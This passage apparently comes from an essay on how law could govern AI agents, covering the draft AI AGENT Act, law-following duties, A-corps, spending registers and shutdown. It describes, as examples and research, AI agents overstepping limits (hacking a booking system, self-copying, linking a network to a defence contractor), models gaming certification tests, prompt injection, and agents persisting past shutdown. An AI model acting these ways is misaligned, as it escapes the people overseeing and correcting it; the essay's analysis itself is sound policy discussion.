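
No contract could waive these duties. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* does allow agents to earn commissions through affiliate links, as long as they do not put their own interests above the consumer's. An agent could earn a commission on the $300 record player, but could not pick the $350 one for the sake of a commission.

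The draft's wording places the duties on a "software-based agent", which is not a legal person and could not pay a fine. The agent's provider must take reasonable steps to make it comply, and the FTC can pursue the provider for a pattern of violations. Congress could therefore nominally assign duties to software without giving it any legal status, as Virginia did with delivery robots.

Buying Fowler's eggs would look like a violation, because he had asked only for a search. But the draft bill gives users no right to sue, and one unwanted grocery order is unlikely to amount to a pattern. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not settle when an agent binds its user, or who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake or is manipulated by prompt injection. The bill also does not address agents that work through the user's own browser, as Perplexity's Assistant does on Amazon.

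Compliance would burden small developers and even hobbyists, because the draft counts a user who runs his own agent as a provider. The stronger objection is that a platform that must admit outside agents gives attackers more ways in. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* observes that the protections the plan relies on are not yet in place. Platforms could still set reasonable security standards and refuse agents that fail them.

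### A duty on the software to obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) addresses agents that break the law on a user's behalf. As Hernandez Delgado explains the proposal, the law would impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights, and developers would have to build agents that refuse illegal instructions. Regulators could require proof that an agent refuses such instructions before it is used, at least in high-risk work such as government. Courts could also treat contracts made by non-compliant agents as void.

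She finds Spanish and British legal models for imposing duties on entities that are not legal persons. A Spanish investment fund is not a legal person, but it has its own tax number and assets, and a claimant can sue it in its own name. It needs the securities regulator's approval before it can start business. An AI agent could have a similar fund to pay for its wrongs, with a human or company as its representative, and a regulator could withdraw its licence.

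Her main objection is technical. A model may recognise a test, behave lawfully until it passes, and act differently afterwards, so certification would reward models for appearing to obey. Another problem is that an agent that follows the letter of the law will find loopholes, but following its spirit requires the kind of value judgment that the proposal was supposed to avoid. She recommends monitoring agents after release and restricting what they can do, which would add to the cost of testing.

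A law-following agent might have refused to hack the Australian fitness studio's booking system, but it would still have ordered the 1,000 boxes of paper, because buying too much paper is legal.

### A company for every group of agents

Before a court can punish or stop an AI agent, it has to know which one acted. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a man lets Claude speed up his home internet. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of the agents connected his network to a defence contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to having run the one that approved the connection.

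Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Its owner would give a secret digital key to an AI manager, which could issue weaker keys, or tokens, to other agents. One token might only let an agent read network settings, and another might let it spend up to $100. Any act done with a valid token would be the A-corp's act, even if the agent had exceeded its role. Investigators could trace the tokens to the A-corp and its registered owner.

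The A-corp proposal also predicts that this structure would make AI systems respond to penalties. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so the AI systems in charge of an A-corp would avoid sharing control with agents likely to waste its assets. Over time each A-corp would develop fairly stable aims, and the threat of losing its assets would deter it.

Kolt's argument supports the opposite conclusion. An AI manager that guards the company's money for its own purposes has a conflict of interest with the human owner. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might take the money out as dividends, and suggest that some owners would let their AI systems use part of it as a kind of salary. They also favour limited liability, at least at first, which raises Zucca's problem again. The part of the plan that traces acts to an owner is more convincing, and it would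 work even if fines had no effect on how AI systems behave.

### Showing the supplier the limit

Tokens could also settle many disputes over authority. Arbel and colleagues propose a public register that shows how much each agent may spend, on what, in which markets and until what date. A supplier's computer would check the register before accepting an order.

If the office had registered a limit of $1,000, the order for 1,000 boxes would have failed, much as a card payment above the credit limit fails. The manager's limit would have been visible to the supplier instead of private, so nobody would need to argue about apparent authority. The register would limit the size of mistakes but wouldn't prevent smaller ones, so an order for 16 boxes, costing $960 in total, would still have gone through even though she had asked for 10.

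Shops would have to install the checks and might lose customers whose agents failed a check. Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough shops would do this voluntarily. They want the law eventually to require the checks, perhaps by making businesses that skip them share liability. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot has no chance to check anything beforehand, so after an accident the register would only help to find the owner.

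Technical permission also differs from legal authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that existing protocols can show that a system authorised an agent, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person validly granted the authority. An employee with no authority to make purchases could still give an agent a working token. Registration would have to connect the token to someone who could lawfully issue it.

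### Moving the loss away from consumers

The European Law Institute's exception for assistants that defy reasonable expectations would protect consumers more simply, by changing who pays. American law already does something similar with stolen credit cards, capping what a cardholder owes for unauthorised use at $50. Banks bear much of the remaining loss, so they have a reason to build systems that spot odd purchases across millions of accounts, which no cardholder could do.

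The comparison is imperfect, as Davis Wright Tremaine also finds, because the consumer chose the agent and gave it access. A consumer who never pays for the agent's mistakes has little reason to set a spending limit, and the shop may be unable to notice them. If the purpose is to make somebody supervise the agent, it would be better to let the shop keep its money and have the developer compensate the consumer, since the developer sees the errors of all its users' agents and can correct them.

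### What survives a shutdown

Only some of these remedies give anyone a new way to stop an agent, and what they stop differs.

| Remedy | Who could stop what | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act | The user could withdraw the agent's access to a platform, and the FTC could deregister the provider | The agent's work on smaller websites |
| Law-following duty with a licence | A regulator could withdraw the licence | Unlicensed copies |
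| A-corp | The authorities could confiscate its assets and dissolve it | The AI systems that ran it |
| Public register of authority | The owner could cancel a token or let it expire | Trade with anyone who does not check |
| Consumer exception | It gives nobody a new power to stop the agent | The agent itself |

Switching off an agent does not cancel the legal effects of what it has already done. If the office shuts down its agent on Friday, it still has to pay for the orders that suppliers have accepted. If the agent emailed an offer on Thursday, the recipient could still accept it on Monday and form a contract, unless the office withdraws it first. Similarly, under agency law, a dismissed buyer can still bind her employer to a supplier who reasonably believes that she works there.

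Shutting down an agent does not destroy the money it controls, but if the agent held the only key to a cryptocurrency wallet, the owner might hesitate to shut it down for fear of losing access to the money. A company also continues to exist after losing its AI manager, as it would under Delaware's draft.

Most of this is desirable. Suppliers would refuse to deal with AI agents if users could cancel their debts by shutting the agents down. The danger is that some arrangements can restart an agent after it has been shut down. A company bound to follow a program, as in Bayern's method, could rent new computers and run another copy of the agent.

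The agents that an agent creates can also keep running after it stops, and Kolt cites research suggesting that stopping an agent may mean stopping all of them. The draft AI AGENT Act restricts transfers of authority only when another entity operates the receiving system, so it arguably would not cover copies an agent makes of itself within the same provider's service. A-corp tokens handle this better if cancelling one token also cancels those issued from it.

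Putting an expiry date on tokens may be the most useful safeguard. If every token lapsed after 90 days unless a human renewed it, the agent whose founder had died would lose its authority without anyone having to find the agent. Suppliers that checked tokens would stop accepting its orders, though it could still spend cryptocurrency with suppliers that didn't check.

### Europe's stop button

Kolt notes that the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight only in certain contexts. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, override their output and halt them with a stop button or similar procedure. Businesses that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary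 training and authority. Article 72 also requires developers to keep monitoring their systems after sale.

If Luna ran its shop in Paris, Article 14 would probably apply when it chose employees but not when it ordered stock. It would not cover Fowler's eggs or the office's paper either. Even for high-risk systems, the Act generally requires that a person be able to intervene, not that they approve each action. The ability to intervene is of limited use if the agent can finish the task before that person reads the first alert.

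The Act also does not change contract law. It does not determine whom a system's orders bind, and ignoring Article 14 would not release a company from its contracts. Pressing a system's stop button does not notify the company's suppliers that the agent has lost its authority.

### Courts or legislatures?

Leaving these problems to the courts has advantages. Judges decide after seeing what an agent did, whereas legislators have to guess which designs will matter. A later court can also narrow a bad ruling. Courts already have much of what they need. Gervais and Nay conclude that attributing an agent's conduct to people achieves the practical results that supporters of personhood want and keeps humans responsible.

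Ordinary negligence law can also require oversight. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that a company cannot excuse itself by saying that its agent's exact behaviour was unpredictable, because the general kind of harm is now foreseeable. On that view, no responsible director could approve an AI agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. A court may soon consider what precautions a developer must take, since California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

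But courts hear only the disputes that people bring, and few people would sue over $31.43. A judge who orders Fowler's bank to refund him cannot set up a register of AI agents or make every supplier check for revoked tokens. If an agent has no identifiable owner, there may be nobody to sue. Gradual lawmaking therefore works best for agents whose users are known and solvent, and those users already have the strongest reason to supervise their agents.

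When a legislature decides these questions openly, people can object before a rule takes effect. Unlike a court, a legislature can also create registers, set capital requirements and give people the power to stop an agent. It can also require the human control that Hoel and Aguirre want over every AI system. It would be sensible for judges to settle disputes over individual orders, and for legislatures to decide who must be identifiable and who must be able to stop an agent.

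However, an open process does not guarantee an answer. The draft AI AGENT Act would let agents into America's largest online shops within about a year of enactment. It would set up a working group of federal agencies to develop proposals on losses caused by "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". The group's task would be to prevent harm to businesses and the government, with no mention of consumers.
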